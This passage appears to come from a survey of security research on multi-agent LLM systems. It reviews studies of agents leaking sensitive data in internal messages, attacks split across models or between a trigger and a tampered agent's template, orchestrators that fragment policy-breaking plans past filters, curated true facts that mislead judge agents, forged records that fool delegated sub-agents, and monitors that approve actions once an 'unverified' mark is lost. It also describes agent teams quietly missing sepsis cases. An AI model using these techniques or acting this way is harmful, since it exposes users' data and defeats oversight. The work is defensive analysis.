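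The rise from 43.2% to 68.9% comes entirely from messages between agents. Shared memory added nothing to the total, because every run that leaked there also leaked in a message or the final answer. The comparison is somewhat unfair to the two-agent system, since a single agent also calls tools and writes logs, which the total leaves out. In a smaller test of 100 scenarios per model, agents sent unneeded sensitive data to outside tools in 62% to 86% of scenarios.

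All five models leaked more in internal messages than in final answers. Claude 3.5 Sonnet leaked in 3.3% of its final answers, and in internal messages in 28.1% of runs. For GPT-4o the figures were 17.2% and 76.8%, and for Mistral Large 47.5% and 96.2%. A model that rarely leaks to its user may therefore leak much more often to another agent.

In 41.7% of all runs, the final answer was clean but something leaked internally. The paper states that audits of final answers miss 41.7% of violations, but they would miss more than that, because about 61% of the runs that leaked anywhere had a clean final answer. In a separate set of tests, an output filter cut leaks in final answers from 48% to 1% but left internal leaks at 31%.

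### When an internal message becomes a leak

Whether the scheduling agent leaked anything is debatable, because both agents belonged to the same system and no outsider saw the record. El Yagoubi and colleagues call this a violation of data minimisation, the principle that a system should share only what a task requires, though they accept that it isn't necessarily a breach of confidentiality. They add that such sharing increases the risk of a later breach, and that data protection laws such as the EU's GDPR may require minimisation even within an organisation.

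The 68.9% figure is therefore best read as a measure of unnecessary exposure. It does not mean that two-agent systems disclose patient records to outsiders in 69% of cases. The internal messages still matter, since in *OMNI-LEAK* the stolen social security numbers passed through such messages before the email agent sent them out.

A message becomes a leak in the stronger sense when it reaches someone who isn't entitled to the information. This can happen even if no one sends it outside the company. For example, contractors may be able to read the system's message log, or the second agent may work for a different employee.

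*PiSAs* (Gupta, Mohammadi Sepahvand and colleagues, 2026) examines that last possibility, in which several employees share one system. Its benchmark of 265 scenarios labels each piece of information by whether it belongs in the task and which users may see it. An agent arranging a meeting needs to know that an employee is busy from ten to eleven, but not that the reason is a medical appointment. A fact can also be relevant to a task but off limits to one of the people involved. Gupta and colleagues found that giving each user's agent only that user's data reduced violations, mostly because the agents shared less of everything. Adding memory made agents better at leaving out inappropriate information, but they also exposed more information to the wrong users.

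Ogundoyin and Ikram (2026), in *When Agents Talk, Secrets Travel*, also define a leak by who receives the information. They added agents to 485 of the *AgentLeak* scenarios, up to a total of ten agents per scenario. They treated the two original agents as entitled to the data and the new agents as not entitled to it. In ordinary runs with Qwen3-32B, protected information reached a new agent in 35 to 50% of scenarios, depending on the layout.

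The corresponding figure for two agents is zero only because there are no new agents to receive information. The researchers also left the access rules unchanged when they added agents, whereas a company would presumably decide what each new agent was allowed to see. The differences between systems are more informative. In the same layouts, information reached new agents in 9 to 12% of scenarios with Gemini 3.7 Flash and 57 to 66% with GPT-5 mini. Gemini rarely passed on identifiers such as social security numbers, but it passed on criminal histories in 63.6% of cases.

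The software connecting the agents also affected how often information leaked. In a hierarchy of seven agents built with AutoGen, protected information reached a new agent one step away in 34.0% of runs, but only 2.8% when it had to pass through an intermediary. With LangGraph, another framework, the rates were 55.9% and 60.3%. Ogundoyin and Ikram think this is because a detail survives in AutoGen only if agents repeat it in each new message, while LangGraph keeps it in a shared state that later agents can read. AutoGen's intermediaries weren't designed to block leaks, so a company shouldn't rely on them to do so.

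Defining leaks by recipient also makes them easier to prevent while keeping the system useful. When El Yagoubi and colleagues removed all unneeded fields from internal messages and memory, internal leaks fell from 31.5% to 2.4%, but task success also fell, from 78.6% to 73.9%. Ogundoyin and Ikram compared removing every sensitive detail with removing only those the recipient wasn't entitled to. Both methods stopped about the same number of leaks, but removing every sensitive detail preserved only 20.5% of the permitted disclosures, compared with 94.1% for the selective method.

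### Leaks that need no attacker

The questioner in the Honolulu scenario set out to learn a secret and asked for its pieces in a useful order. Most of the leaks in *AgentLeak* required no such effort. Half of its scenarios contain no attack, and the rest include either manipulated outside content, such as a malicious web page, or a compromised part of the system.

| Type of scenario | Final answers | Messages between agents | Shared memory |
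|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 26.6% | 69.3% | 46.4% |
| Manipulated outside content | 28.4% | 70.6% | 48.2% |
| Compromised component | 26.8% | 66.3% | 45.9% |

The attacks made almost no difference to the leak rate. Elsewhere in the paper, El Yagoubi and colleagues report that four agent frameworks leaked in 28 to 35% of internal messages without attacks, and they attribute the much higher overall rate of 68.8% to the attack scenarios. Their own breakdown rules out that explanation, so the gap must come from some other difference between the two sets of tests.

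The paper's attack success rate of 79.9% counts an attack as successful if any sensitive field leaked through any channel, which usually happened without an attack as well. The rate is accurate by that definition, but it is very weak evidence of what the attackers achieved.

An agent may be more likely to leak a secret when a colleague asks it to confirm a detail than when the colleague asks an open question. In longer runs by Ogundoyin and Ikram, agents disclosed the protected value in 25.9% of turns that asked them to confirm something, and in less than 3% of turns of any other kind.

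Compositional leakage seems to be much rarer when nobody is trying to cause it. Ogundoyin and Ikram checked 172,949 pairs of agents to see whether combining what two agents had seen would reveal a secret that neither had seen alone. An AI judge flagged 503 pairs, but the researchers examined all of them and confirmed none. In 443 pairs there was no evidence of the true value, and in the other 60 one of the agents already had it.

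This is consistent with the high rates Patil and colleagues found, because they built their scenarios so that the pieces would fit together and gave the questioner the plan. *AgentLeak*'s scenarios weren't designed around split secrets. The check also covered only two agents at a time, so it would have missed a secret spread across more, like the one about Honolulu. No one yet knows how often a company's real data is divided this way, and a company would have to look at its own records to find out.

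## Attacks split into pieces that each look harmless

An attacker can split an attack into pieces that each pass inspection and cause harm only when combined, much as compositional leakage splits up a secret. *Adversaries Can Misuse Combinations of Safe Models* (Jones, Dragan and Steinhardt, 2024) shows that a person can do this with two ordinary models, without breaking into anything.

### One person using two models

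An attacker gives the hard but harmless part of a job to a strong model that refuses harmful requests, and the easy but harmful part to a weaker model that refuses less. Jones and colleagues tested this on 300 tasks that each asked for a working program with a deliberate security flaw. Claude 3 Opus nearly always refused and never succeeded alone. Llama 2 70B usually tried, but succeeded in 2% of tasks. The two models together succeeded in 43%.

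The researchers also had each model do both parts, to test whether dividing the job helped even with one model. Llama 2 70B then reached 3.3% and Claude 3 Opus stayed at zero, so the gain came from combining different models. The gain was smaller with other weak models, which were hardly safe to begin with because they succeeded about a quarter of the time alone. Mistral 7B rose from 24% to 50% when combined with Claude 3 Opus, and Mixtral 8x7B rose from 25% to 31%, a difference that could be chance. GPT-4 graded the programs, and its mistakes could affect the small gaps but are unlikely to explain a jump from 3% to 43%.

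In these experiments, the person chooses every model, writes or automates every prompt and can read every output. The models never communicate with each other, and the person uses no one else's permissions. Someone attacking another company's agents has less control, because the company's own software decides which agent receives which piece. But if the agents do combine the pieces, the attack can use that company's tools and data. The 43% is a reason for developers to test models in combination before release, but it is weak evidence of how easily an outsider could get a company's agents to combine the pieces.

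### A trigger in the query and a template in an agent

*Conjunctive Prompt Attacks in Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, by Nokimul Hasan Arif, Qian Lou and Mengxin Zheng, studies an attack split between a user's query and one agent's prompt. A client agent divides the query into parts and sends each part to a remote agent. The attacker has added a hidden template to one remote agent's prompt. The query contains a trigger, a piece of text that does nothing by itself.

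In one of the paper's examples, a traveller asks for flights, a rewards balance and a hotel, and the trigger is in the part about rewards. If the client agent sends that part to the tampered agent, the trigger and the template meet and the agent misbehaves. The chance of success is therefore

P(success) = P(trigger reaches the tampered agent) × P(agent activates once it does)

The attacker doesn't change the model or the client agent, but needs access to both the remote agent and the user's query. Access to the remote agent makes this a member attacker in Yang and colleagues' scheme. The experiment starts with both kinds of access in place and doesn't show how an attacker would get them.

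Arif and colleagues tested whether the combination causes the harm by running the system with neither piece, only the trigger, only the template, and both. The run with neither gives the background rate of misbehavior. If the template alone made the agent misbehave, the tampering would explain the harm regardless of the query, and if the trigger alone did, the attacker wouldn't need to tamper with anything. The combination is the cause only to the extent that the rate with both pieces exceeds what the two would produce separately.

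### Results for the three layouts

The researchers first ran the attack without tuning it, then tuned where they placed the pieces. The rows for the separate layouts show how often the untuned attack succeeded with both pieces present.

| | Gemma-2B | Mistral-7B | LLaMA3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Star, before tuning | 20% | 40% | 20% |
| Chain, before tuning | 10% | 40% | 40% |
| Directed acyclic graph, before tuning | 40% | 10% | 40% |
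| Average of the layouts, before tuning | 23% | 30% | 33% |
| Average of the layouts, after tuning | 60% | 60% | 65% |
| Lowest and highest layout, after tuning | 40% and 100% | 40% and 100% | 30% and 100% |

No layout was consistently the weakest. The acyclic graph had the highest untuned rate for Gemma-2B and the lowest for Mistral-7B. The tuned average for Gemma-2B may be wrong. The paper's main table also gives 80% for one of that model's layouts, and the average of 40%, 80% and 100% is 73%.

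A separate test varied how strongly the trigger drew the router towards the tampered agent. Across the three models, success rose from 20% with no attraction to 80% at the strongest setting in the star, from 15% to 73% in the chain, and from 19% to 76% in the acyclic graph.

### Did the pieces really do nothing alone?

Arif and colleagues write that tuning kept activations near zero unless both pieces were present, but their main results table doesn't support this. The figures below for the three small models come from that table and show one layout per model after full tuning. The other two columns come from a later test on larger models at the strongest router setting. The last row is calculated from the two single-piece rates.

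| Pieces present | Gemma-2B | Mistral-7B | LLaMA3-8B | Llama-4-Scout | GPT-5 mini |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Trigger only | 0% | 10% | 20% | 4% | 5% |
| Template only | 40% | 50% | 20% | 3% | 3% |
| Both | 80% | 100% | 80% | 69% | 73% |
| Expected if the pieces acted independently | 40% | 55% | 36% | 7% | 8% |

With Mistral-7B, the tampered agent activated in half of the trials without a trigger. The rates are all multiples of 10%, so each may be based on as few as ten trials, but five activations in ten would still be very unlikely if the true rate were close to zero.

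The larger models appear to fit the claim much better, but their low activation rate with only the template is poor evidence that the template is harmless alone. The definition of activation used for them requires the trigger to be present, so a run with only the template could never count. The rate for such runs should be exactly zero, and the reported 3% must come from a looser count. The same problem affects a separate check on the small models, which put the template-only rate at 3 to 4%.

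In every column, the rate with both pieces is well above what the two would produce independently. Yang and colleagues single out this study for isolating the effect of composition, and its four conditions suit that purpose. But for the small models, the results show that the combination amplified an effect that already occurred without it. An attacker with a template like the one in Mistral-7B could often succeed without the trigger, and the owner would be more likely to notice an agent that misbehaves half the time for no apparent reason.

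The four conditions also vary the pieces of text but not the number of agents. None gives both the trigger and the template to a single agent working alone, which might respond the same way.

### A simulated router and a marker word

The router in these tests was a probability rule that was more likely to send a part of the request to the tampered agent if that part contained the trigger. The tuning adjusted the strength of this preference as well as the placement of the pieces, so some of the improvement comes from assuming a router that is easier to steer. Arif and colleagues argue that real routers are often sensitive to wording because they rely on keywords or similarity of meaning. That is plausible, but they didn't test a production router, and they present the result as evidence of a class of weakness rather than a measurement of any product.

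They also report a correlation of 0.995 between the product of the two probabilities and the measured success rate. A close match was expected because they measured both probabilities in the same system, and the chance that the trigger arrives, multiplied by the chance of activation once it has, is the success rate by definition. The correlation therefore isn't evidence that the simulated router resembles a real one.

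The attack also did no harm, and was counted as a success when the tampered agent's output contained an agreed marker word. A model trained to refuse dangerous actions has little reason to refuse to print a meaningless word, so an attack that tried to steal records might succeed less often. Restricting which tools the agents could use lowered success with GPT-5 mini from 73% to 62%, and giving each agent only the text it needed lowered it to 58%. Printing a word doesn't require a tool, so the first result is almost no evidence of whether restricting tools would prevent a theft.

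### When the orchestrator does the splitting

An attacker may not have to split up the attack, because the orchestrator already divides requests into subtasks. In *Semantic Intent Fragmentation*, Ahad, Hossain and colleagues (2026) study requests that sound routine but lead the orchestrator to a plan that breaks company policy. In one scenario, a user wants board members to see live customer account figures on their own devices before a meeting. The orchestrator plans three subtasks: extract the records, reformat them for a reporting tool and publish them to an outside workspace. Company policy requires a data protection agreement before such data leaves the company, and the plan doesn't include one.

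The attacker here acts as the user and doesn't plant text or tamper with any agent. The request resembles the harmful ones that Hagag and colleagues studied, but it gives little sign of bad intent. An employee could send it in good faith, and the plan would still break the policy.

Ahad and colleagues tested 14 such requests in finance, security and human resources, with OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss-20b as the orchestrator. An attack counted as successful if the request and all its subtasks passed two content filters, and two judge models classified the plan as a whole as breaking a written policy. Ten of the 14 succeeded (71%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 42% to 92%). The researchers say that in one of the ten, the violation is visible in a single subtask.

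They measure how well a plan hides its purpose with a fragmentation score,

F = 1 − max f(T)

where f(T) is how suspicious a filter finds subtask T, from 0 to 1, and the maximum covers every subtask and every filter. If a filter blocks anything that scores 0.5 or more, a plan gets through whenever F is above 0.5. The paper presents this as a theorem and concludes that no improvement to filters on single subtasks could close the gap. But the theorem only restates the definition. A better filter would give some subtask a higher score, F would fall, and the system would block the plan.

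The experiment's results suggest that a better filter could exist. A language model that checked individual steps found a violation in all 14 plans. In 12 of them, at least one subtask considered alone scored 4 out of 5 on the policy scale, high enough for a whole plan to be judged a violation. According to the abstract, every subtask passed six families of classifier, yet one of the six, WildGuard, flagged 16 of the 42 subtasks. It wasn't much use as a detector, since it also flagged 7 of 24 subtasks from harmless plans. The study supports the narrower claim that general content filters miss breaches of a company's data policy, even when a model given the policy can detect them.

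Its success rate also depends heavily on one judge, which is the defence the paper proposes. The paper reports that this defence, combined with a rule-based check of data flows, caught all ten successful attacks. That result was certain in advance, because an attack counted as successful only if the judge caught it.

Ahad and colleagues argue that better planners make the problem worse, because a smaller orchestrator, Llama 3.1 8B, produced only five successful attacks from the same 14 requests. But it produced no plan at all for five of those requests. Five of its nine plans broke policy, which is hard to distinguish from ten in 14 with so few cases. The language models only simulated the agents' behaviour, so each successful attack produced a forbidden plan rather than a leak.

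### True reports that mislead a group

The pieces can also be true statements. Suppose a warehouse burns down on Monday, and a reader learns that its owner had increased the insurance the Friday before. Together these facts suggest arson. The reader would be much less suspicious if they knew that the insurance goes up on the same date every year. Someone who chooses which facts to publish, and in what order, can create a false belief using only true statements.

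Hu, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Lying with Truths*, built a system of agents that does this deliberately. Three agents under the attacker's control prepare the material. A Writer composes a narrative from truthful fragments, and an Editor arranges the fragments in sequence. A Director simulates how a victim's beliefs would change, to check that the material leads to the intended false conclusion while staying factually correct. In symbols, the team looks for a sequence of evidence S that makes

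P(H | S)

as high as possible, where H is the false claim and P is the victim's belief in it after reading S.

Accounts that appear unrelated then post the fragments publicly. Several victim agents, which the attacker doesn't control, read them and draw their own conclusions. Other agents act as judges, combining the victims' analyses and deciding what to accept as fact. The victims spread the false claim by honestly reporting their conclusions.

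Yang and colleagues class this as an attack on the integrity of a group's decision, since the conclusion needs protecting rather than the accuracy of each message. It differs from prompt injection because the fragments don't have to tell any agent what to do. A filter for planted instructions would find nothing, and a fact-checker could approve every post.

Having several agents matters most for the judges. Suppose a judge gives a claim a 20% chance of being true and thinks an analyst is three times as likely to endorse it if it is true as if it is false. One endorsement raises the chance to 43%, and three independent endorsements would raise it to 87%. But if all three analysts have read the same selected posts, the extra endorsements add almost no information, and the judge should stay close to 43%. To tell these cases apart, the judge would need to know where each analysis came from as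 well as what it concluded.

Each victim reads the fragments separately, so the deception could work on a single agent. Having several victims makes the false belief look better supported than it is. No data leaves the system and no agent exceeds its permissions, so the damage depends on what someone later does with the conclusion.

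## Whether the harm depends on having several agents

A single agent that read the same selection of true but misleading posts might reach the same false conclusion, so it is unclear whether the harm depends on having several agents. The same is true of many of the attacks described so far. To find out, researchers have to change the link between the agents and keep everything else the same. They can give all the tools to one agent. If the harm requires a group, as collusion does, they can instead cut the connection between two agents or hide the messages sent over it.

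### How often researchers make the comparison

Yang and colleagues audited 44 works whose main contribution is evaluating the security of multi-agent systems and found that most lacked a necessary comparison.

| Comparison needed | Works that needed it | Works that made it |
|---|---|---|
| The group against a single agent | 21 | 6 |
| The same group with a relation between agents changed | 36 | 12 |

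Some works needed both comparisons, so the middle column adds up to more than 44. The 15 works without a single-agent comparison show that an attack succeeds against a group, but one agent might have failed just as often. Most of the audited works (39) tested at least two conditions, but these might differ only in whether there was an attack or a defence.

Detailed logs don't make up for a missing comparison. In 20 of the works, the researchers recorded complete runs. These records can show that one agent received malicious information, another saved it and a third used a tool. Only one of the 20, Agent-BOM, also recorded how such events depended on each other. Yang and colleagues point out that even a record of dependencies doesn't prove what caused the harm. To prove the cause, researchers have to replay the run with a step changed or removed.

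In 42 of the 44 works, the same agents took part from start to finish. The other two allowed a limited number of new agents to start during a run, all under one administrator. These setups leave out much of how companies use agents. For example, Anthropic's research system creates sub-agents as it works, and open protocols connect agents that belong to different organisations.

The audit leaves out papers whose main contribution is an attack, including two with useful comparisons. *OMNI-LEAK* varied the number of agents, and the study of split triggers tested each piece of the attack separately.

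Success rates from different papers can't replace a matched comparison, because they count different events. The split trigger had a 73% success rate with GPT-5 mini, compared with 63% for *AgentWorm*, but the split trigger only had to make an agent print a word, while *AgentWorm* had to do harm and spread. A rate that counts only complete attacks also doesn't distinguish an attack that stopped at the first agent from one that stopped after getting through four. Yang and colleagues recommend reporting how often an attack passes each stage.

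### The same requests to one agent and to many

Hagag and colleagues compared a single GPT-4o agent with 12 multi-agent layouts on the same harmful requests in a web browser, a programming environment and a desktop computer. The table shows the share of requests each system completed, and the last column is counted from the published results.

| Setting | Single agent | Lowest layout | Highest layout | Layouts above the single agent |
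|---|---|---|---|---|
| Browser | 10.0% | 3.0% | 38.0% | 7 of 12 |
| Programming | 9.4% | 14.4% | 42.5% | 12 of 12 |
| Desktop | 4.5% | 2.3% | 18.2% | 8 of 12 |

The multi-agent systems did worse than the single agent in 27 of the 36 comparisons, better in seven and the same in two. The desktop results are based on only 44 requests, so the gap between the single agent (two completed) and the worst layout (eight completed) could be due to chance. The largest increases in the other two settings are too big to be due to chance.

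In the browser, the completion rate for harmful requests depended a lot on what each agent could see. An orchestrator that handed its plan to one other agent completed 5% of them, half the single agent's rate. When two specialists divided the work, the rate rose to 38%, and the share of requests refused at the planning stage fell from 75% to 40%. Each specialist saw only its own instructions, which might be just to click a button. In a mesh, where every agent could see the goal, the rate was 7%. In the programming environment, however, the mesh completed 20.6% of requests, more than twice the single agent's rate.

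The choice of model mattered at least as much as how the agents were arranged. GPT-5.4 completed at most 3% of the browser requests, no matter how the researchers divided the roles. It completed none of the programming requests. Llama 70B's completion rate on the browser requests rose from 27% to 42% when two specialist agents shared the work.

Arora, Joel and colleagues (2025) got more mixed results with GPT-4o in *Exposing Weak Links in Multi-Agent Systems under Adversarial Prompting*. They compared a single agent with up to five multi-agent designs on four benchmarks. In 12 of 19 comparisons, the multi-agent system completed fewer harmful tasks than the single agent. (One of the 12 must contain an error, because its outcome categories add up to 113%.) The benchmark closest to the attacks in earlier sections adds malicious instructions to a harmless request. On that benchmark, three of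 the five designs completed harmful tasks more often than the single agent, at rates of 84% to 99% compared with 81.5%.

Some designs completed fewer harmful tasks because they attempted them and failed. On a benchmark of dangerous code, a centralised system built with LangGraph completed 52.8% of the tasks, compared with 62.5% for a single agent. In another 34.9% of cases, the system took harmful actions without finishing the task, compared with 9.9% for the single agent. The system therefore looks safer if only completed tasks count, but if any harmful action counts, its rate is 87.7% and the single agent's is 72.4%.

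*Auditing Agent Harness Safety* (Liu, Guo and colleagues, 2026) tested 210 harmless tasks with one agent and with several, so malicious users rarely explain the violations it found. It concludes that collaboration creates more ways for a system to break its rules. However, one of the three kinds of violation it counts is passing information to an agent that shouldn't have it. A single agent can't do this, which makes the two setups hard to compare. *AgentLeak* had the same difficulty with its single-agent baseline, since all the additional leaks came from messages between agents. Liu and colleagues also found that violations accumulate as runs get longer. Teams produce longer runs, so some of their extra violations may come from the length of the run.

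Neither Hagag and colleagues nor Arora and colleagues tested attacks in which a stranger's web page or file turns a system against an honest user. Liu and colleagues planted instructions in tool outputs as one of several ways to disrupt 105 of their tasks. Malla and Siby's shopping test also used planted content, and it compared a single agent with a team that had the same model and tools. The team was much more vulnerable than the single agent with Claude Sonnet 4.6, but apparently less vulnerable with GPT-5.2.

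### Forged records in Claude Code and Codex

In *Only as Safe as the Weakest Agent*, Keegan Wang and Anantika Mannby varied both whether the orchestrator delegated and how capable the reading agent was. They wrote 180 tasks, each with a question about a fictional event and two possible answers. They planted forged records supporting the wrong answer in a folder of files, but left the genuine record there, so a careful reader could still find the right answer. Most of the forgeries could also be spotted because they were dated earlier than the record they claimed to correct and lacked a catalogue line that every genuine record had.

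An attack counted as successful if the system answered correctly without the forgery but gave the attacker's answer with it. In Claude Code, the orchestrator was Claude Opus 5 and the weaker model was Claude Haiku 4.5. In Codex, OpenAI's coding product, the orchestrator was GPT-5.6-sol and the weaker model was GPT-5.6-terra. One forgery was a note in which a senior archivist claimed that people had misread the record. Another combined this note with a correction notice and several later sources that repeated the false claim. The table shows the number of successful attacks in 180 tasks.

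| Product and forgery | Orchestrator reads alone | Weaker model reads alone | Orchestrator delegates to weaker model | Orchestrator delegates to equal model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code, archivist's note | 1 | 22 | 20 | 0 |
| Claude Code, combined forgery | 1 | 136 | 75 | 0 |
| Codex, archivist's note | 0 | 58 | 44 | 1 |

Each product was much less reliable when its orchestrator delegated to a weaker model than when the orchestrator worked alone, but delegating to an equal model had no measurable effect. When the orchestrators delegated tasks on a folder with no forgery, neither product gave a wrong answer in 180 tasks, so delegating didn't garble the answers by itself.

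The pattern also appeared in a simple agent program that the researchers wrote. In 540 trials, three orchestrators that read the sources without delegating never adopted a claim repeated by several forged sources. They adopted it in 553 of 900 trials (61%) when a weaker model did the reading and in 11 of 540 (2%) when an equally capable one did. The combined forgery also worked in three other kinds of store: an issue tracker, a lab notebook and a policy archive. Across these, it succeeded in 32 of 60 trials when the orchestrator delegated and in none of 59 when the orchestrator worked alone.

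Some forgeries had already fooled the strong models, which left delegation little to add.

| Product | Forgery | Orchestrator reads alone | Orchestrator delegates to weaker model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | Correction notice | 31 | 128 |
| Claude Code | Correction notice without the two flaws | 175 | 173 |
| Codex | Correction notice | 172 | 180 |
| Codex | Correction notice without the two flaws | 180 | 180 |
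| Codex | Combined forgery | 99 | 122 |
| Codex | Repeated claims | 0 | 0 |

Delegation did the most damage when the strong model could detect a forgery that the weaker one often missed. When the correction notice lacked the two flaws, both orchestrators accepted it almost every time, whether they read it themselves or delegated the reading. The paper reports two wrong answers in 1,080 trials for orchestrators reading alone, but that figure excludes all the forgeries that often fooled them. Explicit instructions to automated readers, the usual form of prompt injection, failed wherever the researchers tried them.

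### A new weakness or a weak link?

Haiku 4.5 accepted the combined forgery in 136 of 180 tasks with no other agent involved, nearly twice as often as the two-agent system did. The paper's subtitle, "A Break That Appears Only When the System Is Multi-Agent", is therefore wrong if taken literally. It is true only if the single agent in the comparison is the orchestrator.

Whether the harm is composition-induced or inherited, in Yang and colleagues' terms, depends on which single agent serves as the baseline. The harm looks almost entirely composition-induced when compared with Opus 5 alone, but inherited when compared with Haiku alone, and for the combined forgery it looks smaller than with Haiku alone. A company that replaced Opus with a pair of Opus and Haiku would therefore make its system easier to fool, while one that replaced Haiku with the same pair might make it harder to fool.

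The main title, which says that a system is only as safe as its weakest agent, fits the evidence better. With the archivist's note, each pair's rate was similar to the weaker model's own rate. Wang and Mannby conclude that the reader's weakness, not delegation, is the cause, and the results for equal models strongly support them. The results from a simulated chain also fit this explanation. Five models had to report a conclusion from another agent's work without seeing the source. When an attacker had fooled that agent, the models repeated its error in 751 of 757 trials. They had nothing to check the claim against, so their own ability could hardly have helped.

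But the weaker model's mistakes don't fully explain the system's failures. If the system had simply repeated those mistakes, it should have failed on the same facts. With the archivist's note in Claude Code, 15 of the system's 20 failures were on facts that Haiku had answered correctly alone. With the combined forgery, the system failed on 57 of the 136 facts that had fooled Haiku, which is what chance would predict. The models' answers also vary from run to run. When the researchers repeated a measurement on the same fact, the two results disagreed 13% of the time. The evidence therefore better supports the claim that the system's failure rate rises towards the weaker model's than the claim that the system inherits particular mistakes.

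The orchestrator, Opus 5, was also less careful when it worked from Haiku's report. When Opus read the combined forgery itself, it noticed the missing catalogue line in all 180 tasks and accepted the false claim once. Haiku's report mentioned this kind of problem in 96 tasks, and even with that warning, Opus accepted the claim in 21 of them (22%). When the report left the problem out, Opus accepted the claim in 54 of 84 tasks (64%). These figures don't prove that the omission caused the errors, because Haiku may have left out the warning in harder cases. With the archivist's note, the errors had no clear connection to whether the report included a warning.

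Models also accepted a forged report more often when it came as a sub-agent's result (102 of 120 trials, 85%) than when the same wording came as a message from a fellow agent (18 of 39, 46%). Only the relation between the agents changed in this comparison, so it is the paper's best evidence that interaction itself has an effect. In the main experiment, the instructions differed too, because the weaker model had to choose between two answers when it worked alone but summarise what the files said when it was a sub-agent. Wang and Mannby describe a control that uses the same instructions for both, which was possible only in their own program, but they give no figures for it.

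It can also be hard to predict which agent is the weakest. In a simulated test with a forged document and no folder to search, Opus 5 adopted the false answer 91% of the time and Haiku 4.5 did 26% of the time. When another agent asserted the false answer without a document, Opus never adopted it and Haiku did 28% of the time. Across 18 models, those that resisted one kind of deception tended to be more vulnerable to the other. *The Capability Paradox* (Liu, Holz and colleagues, 2026) likewise argues that smarter auditing agents can make a multi-agent system less secure. A company that replaced its cheapest model with a more capable one might therefore fix one weakness and create another.

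The rates in Claude Code and Codex don't show how often ordinary users would get a wrong answer. The researchers forced the orchestrators to delegate, by removing the file tools in Claude Code and by instruction in Codex. They didn't measure how often either product would have delegated these tasks by choice, or how often it would have chosen a weaker model to do them. The attack also didn't work on a code repository, where an agent could check a claim with a quick search. The harm was a wrong answer about a fictional event. No data left the system and no agent exceeded its permissions, so the experiment provides little direct evidence about how often delegation would make a failed data theft succeed.

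### Teams that act less safely without an attacker

*Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) compared a single agent with a team of nine agents running on the same model. Nobody was trying to deceive the agents. In the team, one agent, the project manager, divided the work among eight coders, who couldn't talk to one another. The researchers ran most combinations of model and team design about 30 times.

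One task was to write a program that decides which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The program had to catch at least 95% of cases and keep the average cost at or below $1,000 per patient. Treatment cost $4,000 and discharge $500. In the test set of 100 patients, 28 had sepsis, so meeting the safety goal meant treating at least 27 people, at an average cost of at least

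(27 × $4,000 + 73 × $500) / 100 = $1,445

The budget allowed at most 14 treatments, enough to catch half the cases. No program could meet both goals, and the researchers wanted to know which one the agents would give up.

The other task was to recommend 50 news articles that would attract many views but contain little misinformation, and these goals conflicted too. The table shows how many percentage points lower the team scored on safety than the single agent. The safety score is the share of cases caught in the sepsis task and the share of recommended articles that weren't misinformation in the news task.

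| Model | Sepsis | News recommender |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview | 59 | 3 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 36 | 17 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 35 | 12 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 5 | 15 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 1 | 14 |

Mythos Preview, the most capable of the five models, had the largest gap on one task and the smallest on the other, so a company that tested its team on only one task could have drawn the wrong conclusion about the other. A team that treats fewer patients comes closer to meeting its budget, which it was also instructed to do, so a lower score isn't necessarily a security failure. But the same model made a different trade-off when it worked in a team, with the same task and goals.

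Srinivasan and colleagues think the main reason is diffusion of responsibility, in which each member of a group leaves a problem to someone else. Agents in teams were less likely to run the finished program on real data, so they often didn't find out that it was missing patients. When they did find out, they were less likely to fix it. Across the five models, the single agent caught 24 percentage points more sepsis cases than the team. After the researchers accounted for whether any agent had tested the program, noticed harm and tried to fix it, the gap shrank to about four points, so these behaviours statistically account for 84% of it.

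The same behaviours explain much less of the gap for the recommender, at 16%, and even that could be due to chance. The sepsis figures don't prove that the behaviours caused the gap either, because the researchers observed the behaviours without controlling them. Claude Sonnet 4.6 identified the behaviours from transcripts and had access to each run's final result. This may have influenced which behaviours it identified, even though the researchers required it to support every judgement with a quotation.

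If agents pay less attention to the whole task when they work in a team, even without an attack, this may account for some of the extra harm in attack experiments. When a team leaks more than a single agent after reading planted text, the agents may have been more likely to follow the text because another agent passed it on, or each may have left the checking to the others. Comparing one agent with a team can't separate these explanations.

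Srinivasan and colleagues narrowed down the cause by keeping all nine agents and changing how they shared responsibility. In one version, the project manager made one coder responsible for the safety of the whole program and allowed that coder to change any file. Across the five models, this raised the share of sepsis cases caught by 26 percentage points, slightly more than replacing the team with a single agent did. Adding a written statement of the safety requirements increased the gain to 32 points. Having agents review each other's work didn't reliably help, even when reviewers had instructions to look for safety problems.

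The responsible coder improved the recommender by only 1.5 points on average. When the team also had the written requirements, it recovered 8.5 of the 12.4 points that separated it from the single agent. In a third set of tasks, where agents wrote consulting proposals, the gap was clear with Opus 4.1 but generally smaller with the newer models. The researchers tested only Claude models, so the size of these gaps in teams built on other companies' models is unknown.

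## Why checks on single agents miss these attacks, and what closes the path

Many defences can miss these attacks because they examine only a prompt and the action an agent is about to take. *SafeFlow* (2026) compares its own defence for multi-agent systems with three tools of this kind, which don't use the messages that agents exchanged earlier. In *OMNI-LEAK*, such a tool would detect that the email agent was about to send a message, but not that the request had started in a public table.

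### What a message loses on the way

Whether an action is legitimate often depends on who wrote the instruction, what the user wanted done and whose permission covers it. In the ServiceNow demonstration, an ordinary user had written the instruction, but the second agent received only a request from another agent, and it had the administrator's privileges. Yang and colleagues note that summarising or delegating can drop a fact that a later decision needs. A filter that reads only the last message can't recover that fact.

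In *Silence Is Endorsement*, Hu (2026) measured this loss with no attacker involved. Hu wrote 40 risky requests, such as giving a contractor access to a dashboard, each with a note claiming that the action was authorised. One version of the note marked the claim as unverified, and another omitted the mark. A monitor model then approved or refused the action. Llama-3.1-8B approved 5% of the actions with the mark and 60% without it, while Qwen2.5-14B approved 9% with it and 98% without it.

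Ordinary handoffs between models often removed the mark showing that a note was unverified. Models that summarised the note dropped the mark in 10 to 13% of outputs, and models that shortened it for storage dropped the mark in 36 to 90%. After a note had passed through one model of each kind, three monitors approved 57 to 81% of the risky actions, compared with at most 5% when the mark was intact.

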